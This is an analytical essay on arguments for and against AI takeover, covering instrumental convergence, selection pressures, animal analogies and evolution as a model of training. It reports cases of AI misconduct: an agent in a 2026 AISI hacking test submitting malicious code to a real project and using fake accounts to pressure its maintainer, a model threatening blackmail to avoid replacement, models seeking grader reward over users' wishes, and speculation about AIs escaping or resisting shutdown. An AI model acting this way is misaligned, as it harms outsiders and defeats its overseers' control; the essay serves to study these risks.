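In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds a few general tendencies, including a preference for keeping options open, but thinks they give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. This helps correct the idea that the mathematics alone makes disaster likely. But developers don't pick an AI's desires at random, so we can't infer much from the result about any particular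 system.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes only the claim that an agent would protect its goal from change, on the grounds that an agent that has given up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing at anything it wants. One could reply that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to give it up, and can see that doing so would mean fewer letters. Whether or not the objection succeeds, it doesn't affect the agent's reasons to stay running and gather resources.

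Pinker also considers it absurd that an AI smart enough to rearrange matter could misunderstand a simple request, because working out what people mean is part of intelligence. A superintelligence would probably understand its makers very well. But Pinker himself says that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, so an AI could understand what people meant and still not want to do it.

### Competition as a kind of selection

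The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks answers the argument from evolution more directly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition among companies and armies is already a form of natural selection, in which organisations that hand more decisions to effective AIs beat those that don't. He expects the most effective AIs to be deceptive and power-seeking, with few moral constraints.

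*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates this argument and counts as "selfish" any trait that expands AIs' influence at human expense. An AI can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. For example, it might help people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. This broader definition makes the claim easier to defend, but moves it away from the drive to dominate that Pinker has in mind. Humanity could still lose control to such systems simply by relying on them more and more.

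Boudry and Friederich answer that fierce competition can make products safer. Flying has become much safer because airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Safety standards in nuclear power rose, although some critics had expected competition to erode them.

These examples show what customers and regulators can achieve, but they depend on people noticing the danger. Plane crashes make the news and harm the airline's own passengers, whereas a company might lose no customers over an AI fault that harmed only outsiders. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason why those difficulties would favour selfishness.

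In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without anyone in charge. The digital world Tierra is an example of an ecosystem. Its programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites and deception have appeared there although nobody selected for them. Tierra is good evidence that blind selection works on software much as it does on animals, at least in a sealed environment.

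Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Breeders select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which shrinks the advantage that lets humans stay in control. Müller and colleagues add that when companies publish their models for download, anyone can copy and alter them.

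In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This reply has the same weakness as his other chess example. His answer about downloadable models is better. He points out that medieval farmers were still breeding their crops, even though they produced the varieties through countless separate choices.

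How well breeding works depends on how much the breeders can see. Suppose 1% of a developer's model versions break rules and hide it, and this raises their scores enough that the developer copies them 10% more often than honest versions. After 50 rounds of copying, the ratio of cheating to honest versions grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and slightly more than half of all versions cheat. If testers also catch and discard one in ten cheating versions each round, the ratio is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per round, and the cheating versions slowly die out.

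The numbers are invented, but the example shows how domestication can go wrong even when people keep control of reproduction. In both cases people do all the selecting and nobody wants cheats, but without testers they can't see the trait that spreads. Boudry thinks deception lowers a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models that show it, but that is true only of the deception they find.

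Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral, by accident or through malice. Attempts to destroy it could then favour the versions that are hardest to destroy, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest rather than the end of the world, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the feral ones, as antivirus software does with computer viruses. He notes that predators rarely kill off all their prey, but concedes that humans wiped out several large species. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave them and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI selected for docility might likewise stay somewhat docile after escaping.

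### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 show

Pinker wrote in 2018 that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. No AI has taken over since, but some have gone well beyond the limits their users intended.

The most striking case happened in July 2026 at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute set seven models a hacking exercise, in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company-style network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 of the 122 runs included actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise, 19 actions in all. Nearly all of them came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Combining the report with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives these figures:

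| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so to finish the exercise, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. But the agent was trying to gain access to one network, and there is no sign that it sought power for any larger purpose.

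The setup certainly contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its limits, and the instructions didn't forbid it to target outsiders. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the agent had open internet access and safeguards were missing. His view seems fair for the hacking, since the exercise was about hacking, but less convincing for the deception of a stranger. The agent also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

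Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so AISI needed to know whether it took them for characters in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from the moment before it submitted the code, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. They edited its summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let it continue or asked it directly about the situation.

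With about four such edits, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). This supports Boudry's hope that people can keep AI within limits by instruction, though that failure rate is still alarming.

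Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between what models say and what they do in six of the seven models they compared. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned a possible alignment test, so it could behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They also invented 100 scenarios and found that other models would make similar attacks in them.

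These experiments used simulations with the safeguards off, so they can't measure how often such conduct happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how much the rate varies. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests where Claude might have had internet access found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, and a scan of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no others as serious. In all four cases, Claude had been incorrectly told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

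Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, and that biased reasoning had declined over time across its released models. If that decline is real, developers are selecting against at least one bad trait with some success, as Boudry would expect. However, Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it acknowledges that it is hard to build tests that predict real-world behaviour.

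The AISI incident involved harmful means to an assigned goal, whereas Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for an unintended goal. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers hope that a model trained this way will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers want.

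Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

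This result undermines the choice between "designed" and "evolved" on which the original argument depends. o3 learned to favour its grader over its users during training. Nobody designed it to do so, and it didn't compete for survival in the wild. One run without safety training can't show how common the problem is in released models, and wanting a high score differs from wanting power. Still, an AI that cared above all about its score could have a reason to take control of the scoring, much as the archive's AI had a reason to disable the off switch.

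### Motives learned from human writing

Zador and LeCun wrote their essay in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by evolved creatures, much of it about ambition, revenge and the fear of death. An AI might pick up human motives from this text without evolving.

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude played an email agent at an invented company. It discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry thinks Claude was simply continuing a story. The scenario was full of hints towards blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write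 romance in a romance novel.

This explanation is plausible, but it gives little support to the claim that only evolved creatures seek power. If a model can imitate a schemer well enough to send the threat, the victim is no better off because the model doesn't "really" want to survive. Boudry largely accepts this and considers such role-play reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

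Imitation would make a takeover less likely in one respect. A model that behaves like a villain only when the story calls for one would probably stop when the setting changed, and taking over the world would require persistence across many settings. Human writing is also full of loyalty, kindness and people who don't want to rule anyone, and developers can train a model to draw on those examples.

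The imitation account explains the AISI incident less well than it explains the blackmail. The exercise involved a difficult task, with no rival and no threat of shutdown. People have long invented supporters to win arguments, so the agent may well have learned the method from them, but its reason for using it seems to have come from the task. One could still say that the agent was playing a hacker in a game, though this is harder to say of the replays in which 16 edits pointed to a real victim and it attacked anyway.

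To help separate the two explanations, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories of people clinging to life and power, then give both the same long tasks with the same chance of being shut down. If only the model trained on the stories resisted shutdown, developers could reduce the danger by changing the training text. If both resisted equally, the cause would more likely be the pursuit of long-term goals, and removing the stories wouldn't remove the danger.

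## Gorillas, chimpanzees and other comparisons used to warn

The gorilla is the best-known animal comparison among people who warn about AI takeover. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes a passage in which Stuart Russell points out that, around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human. This has gone badly for gorillas, since "their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." Russell calls this the gorilla problem and doesn't want humans to end up in the same position with superintelligent machines.

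The mountain gorilla population has grown from several hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand because governments and charities chose to protect the animals. This recovery illustrates Russell's point as well as a decline would, since the gorillas had no part in the decision.

Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with an unfinished fable about sparrows who are tired of building their own nests. They decide to find an owl chick and raise it to build nests and watch for the cat. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame an owl before bringing one home, but most of the others think finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind try to work out how to tame an owl, which is difficult without one to practise on.

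Geoffrey Hinton prefers to compare AI to a "cute tiger cub". According to Fortune (2025), he thinks people should worry about AI unless they can be very sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up.

### The second species argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the argument behind these stories in *AGI safety from first principles*, a 2020 report. He called it the "second species" argument because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Written out as an analogy, it goes roughly like this:

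1. Humans control what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. People may build AI that is much more intelligent than humans.
4. So AI could come to control what happens to humans.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) makes a similar argument but concludes only that people face the problem of keeping power forever over something more powerful than themselves. He thinks they can solve it by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

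Ngo's full argument depends less on the comparison with apes. He defends four claims about AI that are close to the four premises of the takeover argument. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident that those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He admits that his arguments about their goals may rely too much on treating AI as human.

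In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) calls the chimpanzee version of the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". In a later essay, he reduces the argument to the premise that advanced AI would be like a second species more powerful than humans and the conclusion "That's scary." He likes this version when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

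### Was it intelligence that put humans in charge?

Strength can't explain why humans control what happens to gorillas, since a gorilla is much stronger than a person. But greater intelligence doesn't always bring control either. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice. Perhaps control comes only past some threshold, which humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. If so, a superintelligence would be on the same side of the threshold as humans, and its lead over us might not give it the kind of control that our lead gives us over chimpanzees.

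Russell's definitions make the link between intelligence and power look firmer than it is. He calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, and he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. By these definitions, a much more intelligent machine is almost automatically powerful. Carlsmith instead uses "intelligence" to mean abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, so he has to ask separately whether these abilities bring power.

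He also notes that one uneducated person without help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Educated people can also do badly. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but they seem not to have known how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

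The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses cases like this one to argue that humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, the growing stock of know-how that dolphins lack. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, estimates that there were perhaps a few hundred thousand humans 70,000 years ago, compared with over eight billion today. That growth fits Henrich's view, since humans back then already had brains like ours.

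A simple model shows why passing things on matters so much. Suppose each generation invents *n* new techniques and passes on a fraction *r* of all the techniques it has. The stock stops growing when each generation loses as many techniques as it invents, which happens at

stock = *n* ÷ (1 − *r*)

| New techniques per generation | Share passed on | Eventual stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 20 |
| 20 | 50% | 40 |
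| 10 | 90% | 100 |
| 10 | 99% | 1,000 |

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, doubling inventiveness only doubles the stock of knowledge, while raising the share passed on to the next generation from 50% to 99% makes it 50 times as large. A band of chimpanzees could include several good inventors and still have accumulated little knowledge after a thousand generations.

### What each explanation implies for AI

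If individual intelligence put humans in charge, the warning sign is a single system that can outthink any person. It might appear suddenly, and its builders might be the only people who know about it.

If culture and cooperation explain human dominance, a lone superintelligence is less frightening, because it could be as helpless as Burke and Wills. It would need equipment, helpers and a great deal of unwritten practical knowledge. But AI is extremely good at passing on what it learns, the most important factor in the table. Every copy of a model has whatever the model learned in training, whereas each human child has to start again and takes about twenty years to catch up. This advantage is large but incomplete, because what one copy later learns on the job reaches the others only through shared notes or further training.

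Carlsmith also argues that the most powerful human actors have always been countries, companies and other groups with technology, but that AIs could form groups and invent technology too. Unlike a company of people, one made up entirely of AIs might not be limited by what people can do or guided even partly by what people value. He concedes that the role of groups and culture is one of the main ways his picture of intelligence and power could mislead.

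If the cultural explanation is right, humans have an advantage that gorillas never had, because they can learn from what AIs discover. If an AI discovers a better battery, people can build it too, whereas gorillas can't read our books. People would fall behind only if AIs kept their discoveries to themselves or made them faster than anyone could follow. This explanation therefore makes a takeover look slower and easier to notice, though I don't think it rules one out.

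In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo writes that human success also required a relentless drive to survive and thrive. An AI might have no such drive, or might pursue survival only as a means to something else, as in the example of the archive's letters.

### Gorillas did not design humans

People can shape AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution and the whales in the fable had no such influence either. Carlsmith considers this a more important weakness in the analogy than the point about mice. He doesn't think it settles the matter, because people may have some control over the process but not enough to get the result they want.

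Bostrom's sparrows are a better analogy than gorillas here because they choose to raise an owl. But owls eat small birds, so the fable assumes a dangerous motive, which is one of the things a warning about AI has to establish. A fairer fable would have the sparrows partly design an egg and hatch from it an animal that no sparrow has ever seen, without knowing what it will eat.

The tiger cub comparison has the same fault, because a grown tiger is dangerous largely because its ancestors hunted. Tigers are also less intelligent than their keepers, and zoos hold them safely, so the comparison taken literally suggests that good containment would be enough. It still fairly illustrates that good behaviour in something weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong, though Barnett's complaint about the lion cub also applies here.

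Hinton has also looked for a hopeful comparison. According to Fortune (2025), the only case he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He proposes giving AI something like a maternal instinct, so that "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies."

Another case is a fungus that infects carpenter ants. It has no brain, yet it makes the ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto a leaf, where the ant dies and the fungus releases its spores. The fungus works from inside the ant's body, and a baby's control over its mother likewise depends on instincts she already has. Both cases suggest that the weaker party can stay in control if it has shaped the stronger one's motives or can act on them directly. Developers have that kind of access to an AI during training, but evolution fitted babies to mothers over millions of years,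 and nobody has yet shown that training can produce anything as dependable.

### Emus and cats

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski collects cases in which clever creatures fail to control simpler ones. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, he imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could study feline psychology for the rest of his life and not talk the cat into it. Cegłowski anticipates the objection that Hawking was disabled, and replies that an AI would start out on a server, without a body, and would also have to persuade people to do things for it. He then imagines Einstein, who was strong enough to use force, trying the same task, and expects the cat to put up a good fight.

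However, people do get cats into carriers by putting food inside, wrapping the cat in a towel or, if necessary, asking someone else to do it. Owners also decide whether most pet cats will ever have kittens. A cat can successfully resist being put in a carrier and still have very little control over its life.

The cat comparison also makes persuasion look harder than it would be for an AI. Cats don't understand arguments or use money, but an AI could persuade, pay or deceive people, and it learns from an enormous record of people doing this to one another. People can also refuse, as the maintainer did when Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure him.

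Cegłowski's emu example is based on a real event in 1932, when Australian soldiers took machine guns to Western Australia to kill emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered, the soldiers shot far fewer than they had hoped, and the army withdrew, which Cegłowski describes as the emus winning the war.

The emus won only that campaign. Hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties on emus in six months of 1934, and farmers put up fences. On King Island and Kangaroo Island, the local emus had already died out in the early nineteenth century, soon after sealers and settlers arrived. The emus' victory is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would win every contest at the first attempt, but what happened to them otherwise suggests that the cleverer side can still win if it keeps trying and finds a more mundane method that works.

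But people could use the time between attempts far better than emus did, by finding out what had gone wrong, shutting down the systems involved and warning everyone else. How much a failed takeover would help people therefore depends on whether they noticed and acted on it.

### Living beside a stronger species

Humans share the planet with millions of species and have wiped out only a small fraction of them. Some critics of the second species argument infer that misaligned AI would most likely settle into one of the ordinary relations between species:

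- **Mutual benefit.** Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young. The wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys and hardly ever attack them, and may keep other predators away.
- **Avoidance.** Jellyfish sting people, but swimmers find it easier to go somewhere else than to exterminate jellyfish.
- **Indifference.** Most people never think about plankton.

The critics add that greater ability makes both peaceful and violent options easier. An AI able to seize the world's power stations might also be able to invent a better source of energy and leave ours alone.

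Conflict isn't the only possible outcome, but each kind of peace depends on conditions that can change. Horses and humans benefited from each other for thousands of years. Yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960, because farmers had bought tractors. People weren't hostile to horses, but an increase in human ability had made horses easy to replace. Greater ability can therefore lower the odds of cooperation.

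Human indifference endangers anything that lives where people want to build, but not plankton. Most of the animals that humans are now driving towards extinction are losing their habitat to farms, roads and towns, and hardly anyone involved wants them dead. Likewise, while an AI indifferent to people could be harmless if it spent its time on abstract art, it could kill them if it wanted to cover the land with solar panels.

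How likely coexistence looks also depends on which species are counted. Bacteria and plankton make it look almost guaranteed, but they need little that humans want. Large land animals are closer to the position humans would be in with AI, and they have done worse. Wild mammals make up only about 4% of the world's mammals by weight, and people and livestock make up the rest.

Even if humans and AI coexisted stably and comfortably, AI might still have taken over, much as beekeepers control their hives. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that humans could lose control.

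### Cleverness and extinction

Richards and colleagues dispute the idea that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones extinct. They know of no example apart from humans, and they point out that less intelligent species have caused extinctions too. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

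They are right that intelligence doesn't usually decide extinctions. But the second species argument requires only that a large enough lead in intelligence can bring control, and such a lead can do so in some cases without being necessary or always sufficient. The example of Devonian plants also offers little comfort, because it supports a different warning about AI. In *Domination*, the writer and lawyer Butterick expects that the AI most likely to dominate people will be "brutally stupid", more like an advertising network out of control than a genius, and that it will have no intention of dominating anyone.

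Richards and colleagues list three ways one species can drive another extinct: competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or altering the environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, because people supply its energy and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate. They accept that a superintelligence might find humans unnecessary if machines ran every mine, power station, shipping route and chip factory. But they expect robotics to advance much more slowly than software, so people would have many chances to step in.

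That seems a good reason to expect extinction to come late, if at all. It is less relevant to the gorilla problem, since gorillas aren't extinct.

Klotz doubts that general intelligence is a good way to survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and sharks for more than 400 million, while humans can already destroy themselves. The comparison is a little unfair, because Klotz compares whole groups of related species with a single species, and primates as a group go back tens of millions of years. More importantly, surviving isn't the same as being in control. Horseshoe crabs can't stop drug companies from collecting them and draining some of their blood to test vaccines for contamination. The second species argument requires only that humans dominate the planet for now, which Klotz accepts.

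### Dolphins and gorillas side by side

Dolphins and gorillas are both clever animals that live under human power, yet people mention dolphins to make fun of the fear of AI and gorillas to justify it. The difference comes from the part that AI plays in each comparison:

| | The animal stands for | The humans stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins won't take over | AI | Humanity |
| Gorillas lost control of their future | Humanity | AI |

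Each argument would work as well with the other animal. The joke about dolphins could just as easily be "You might as well worry about gorillas," and dolphins depend on human decisions about fishing nets and shipping much as gorillas depend on human decisions about forests.

The dolphin and gorilla comparisons don't contradict each other. A clever animal is no threat to humans, and is also at their mercy, because it lacks technology. Sceptics who cite dolphins assume that AI will stay in the animal's position, while people who cite gorillas assume that it will reach the human one. Neither animal is evidence for either assumption.

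Today's AI fits neither part of the comparison well. Unlike a dolphin, it has learned from more human writing than any person could read. But people still own the power stations and can retrain it or switch it off, and gorillas never had such control over humans. To tell whether this is changing, one would have to look at how much of industry is run by AI without people, whether AI can keep itself running, and whether its copies can work together on something their owners haven't asked for.

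### Possible, but how likely?

Gorillas lost control of their future to humans, a more capable species, without a war and without anyone planning it. Their case shows that the less capable side does not always find a way to stay in charge.

Ngo separates how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it, and borrows an illustration from Russell. Suppose a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, and still think it worth a lot of effort to prepare. Carlsmith notes the obvious difference that, with AI, we build the aliens ourselves. That ought to make preparation easier, but we could also finish building them before we are prepared.

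For the likelihood itself, the apes are almost no help. An old formula known as Laplace's rule estimates the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened before:

chance = (times it happened + 1) ÷ (cases observed + 2)

If the only relevant case is humans and the other apes, the more intelligent side took control in one case out of one, and the rule gives 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%. If every pair of species with a clear difference in intelligence counts, the more intelligent side might have taken control in only one of 1,000 cases, and the rule gives 2 ÷ 1,002, or about 0.2%. Two people could agree on every fact about gorillas and still reach estimates this different, because one expects AI's lead over humans to be like ours over gorillas and the other expects it to be like a chimpanzee's over mice.

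## Human evolution as a model of AI training

The gorilla comparison is about which species ends up in charge, but people who warn about AI also use human evolution to explain where an AI's aims might come from. Natural selection favoured reproductive success and produced humans who want other things, so developers who train an AI for one result may get an AI that aims for another. If the comparison holds, it supports the takeover argument's premise about unintended aims, whether or not those aims include a drive to dominate.

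What natural selection favours is inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an individual spreads its genes. It counts the individual's own children, plus the extra children that relatives have thanks to the individual's help, weighted by relatedness:

fitness = own children + sum over relatives of (relatedness × extra children)

Full sisters have a relatedness of ½. A woman with two children who helps her sister raise one more than the sister could have managed alone therefore scores 2 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. (Strictly, she should leave out any children of her own that she owes to other people's help.)

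Hardly anyone tries to maximise this number. People like sweet food and sex, which for most of human history led fairly reliably to staying alive and having children, but now they drink diet cola and use contraception. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a long review of the debate about this comparison, notes that if people explicitly wanted fitness, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors.

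AI researchers call the equivalent problem inner misalignment. It happens when developers reward the right behaviour in training but the AI still ends up with a different aim. Suppose they train a robot to throw away rubbish in a room where everything on the floor is rubbish. The robot might learn to throw away whatever is on the floor, and nobody would notice until it was used somewhere like a child's bedroom, where it would throw away toys as well. This differs from the King Midas problem, in which the goal he asked for was itself wrong.

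### The argument from Soares and Yudkowsky

Nate Soares of MIRI gave the best-known version in 2022. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Skills such as planning and forming accurate beliefs are useful almost everywhere, so many kinds of training teach them.
2. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in training, and nothing comparable pushes an AI towards the one its developers intended.
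3. At some point an AI will become able to act in situations far outside its training.
4. Its skills will then carry over, and by default its good behaviour won't.

Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which a system's capabilities generalize to new domains but its alignment does not. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and couldn't have reasoned about genetic fitness. Modern humans can, and they have used their reasoning to reach the Moon, but they still don't eat for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

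He imagines a company called OpenMind whose AI training seems to go very well. The AI lets certain characters remove it from video games, doesn't strip-mine in Minecraft, and answers moral questions correctly. Then it becomes far more capable, and its training to accept removal from a game stops working. It starts avoiding shutdown because of instrumental convergence, meaning that almost any agent has reasons to do so.

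Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody could have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail from how natural selection works, and that the results of AI training will be just as hard to predict. Their critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote them in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* as calling a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Soares and Yudkowsky add that engineers will have only one try, because they can test their methods only on AIs too weak to defeat humanity, and the methods must then work on one that could.

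Human evolution shows that a process can favour one thing and produce a mind that wants another. It gives much less support to the claim that disaster is nearly certain. Parents can't predict what their baby will want at forty, but they can be fairly confident that their child won't want to commit mass murder. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that almost all the aims training might produce would be incompatible with human survival.

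It isn't clear that natural selection "failed" with humans. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* summarises a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that people haven't gone extinct and that most of them still want children. Eight billion people is a great success by the standards of other apes. The review answers that the outcome isn't settled, because birth rates in most countries have fallen below the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population steady, and technology is still changing how people live.

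### Where the mapping breaks

Developers train most AI by gradient descent. A program scores the model's output, works out how a small change to each of the model's weights would improve the score, and then adjusts them all slightly. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the model does. The comparison matches the parts like this:

| Human evolution | AI training | Where the match breaks |
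|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Selection acts on whole creatures, while gradient descent adjusts every weight |
| Genome | Weights | A genome holds a plan for a brain that has yet to learn, while weights hold what the AI has learned |
| Ancestral environment | Training | No developer watched over our ancestors or corrected them |
| Modern environment | Use | Modern people learn afresh as they grow up, while a model's weights usually stay fixed in use |

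Unlike a network's weights, a human genome is too small to specify most of what a person comes to know or want. It has about three billion letters, each carrying two bits of information, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections. That is less than one bit for every 10,000 connections. Barnett and his co-authors, who run a company that works on automating jobs, compare natural selection to training a program that in turn trains the network. They are not surprised that such an indirect method gives unpredictable results, and say that this tells us little about a method that adjusts the network itself.

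They prefer to compare gradient descent with the way a person learns over a lifetime, and they write, "You do get what you train for." In their example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

The medieval Church condemned lending at interest, but many merchants raised in that faith charged it anyway, disguised as a fee for changing currency. They had learned both the rule and how to get around it, which is close to what people fear from AI. Children also have evolved social instincts that make them want to fit in. A language model starts without such instincts, though it learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who have them.

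### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope rejects the comparison of ancient people to an AI in training and modern people to the same AI in use. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes people in the two environments as different "training runs", because nobody alive today grew up in the Stone Age. Each brain starts learning from scratch and goes on learning from whatever it finds pleasant or painful. So evolution shows that a system trained in one environment behaves differently from a fresh copy trained in another. That is much less worrying than one trained system changing its behaviour when its environment changes.

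For example, a child who has never tasted ice cream doesn't crave it, but wants more after trying some and enjoying it. In an earlier post, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope concluded that developers can avoid the AI equivalent by not rewarding AI for bad actions. A reader asked whether the proposal was simply to "use the true reward function". Pope had already granted that this isn't easy, since developers often use reward systems that are themselves trained and whose details they don't know.

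Pope describes a human life more accurately than Soares does, but his account still contains a mismatch, now in the reward. Our taste for sugar evolved where sweetness usually meant ripe fruit, and in a supermarket it rewards the wrong purchases. Similarly, AI developers might build a grader with one set of tasks in mind and then use it on another. That is closer to Midas's mistake than to inner misalignment. It is also somewhat easier to fix, because developers can check what the grader has been rewarding more easily than they can check an AI's aims.

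Pope also has an explanation for the leap in human ability, and it gives little reason to expect a similar leap in AI. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection takes a single step. In most animals, all this learning disappears when the animal dies. If human culture saves even one part in 10,000, it passes on the equivalent of

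1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000 updates per generation,

so human knowledge could suddenly grow about 100,000 times as fast as before. Developers don't waste learning on anything like this scale, so Pope sees no hidden reserve for AI to release. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly by doing AI research or by gathering its own data.

From this, Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane clowns who used landmines as hubcaps. Their cars blew up, but other carmakers have nothing to learn from that. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, which defends the comparison between evolution and AI, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the causes in the past case are never quite the same. This objection seems fair. Evolution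 can still show that something is possible, though the differences Pope describes matter a great deal to how often it happens.

### Does it help that an AI knows what people want?

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't give them a desire for it and instead gave them hunger and lust. Pope's earlier post contrasts this with modern AI, which encounters human values throughout its training text. A model that already has the concept of honesty might need only a little training to care about it.

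Defenders of the analogy reply that people have known about genetic fitness for decades and still don't want it. Soares adds that although chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, a cleverer chimpanzee would be no more likely than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. Similarly, in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Claude Mythos 5 carried out attacks that it often described, when asked, as out of bounds.

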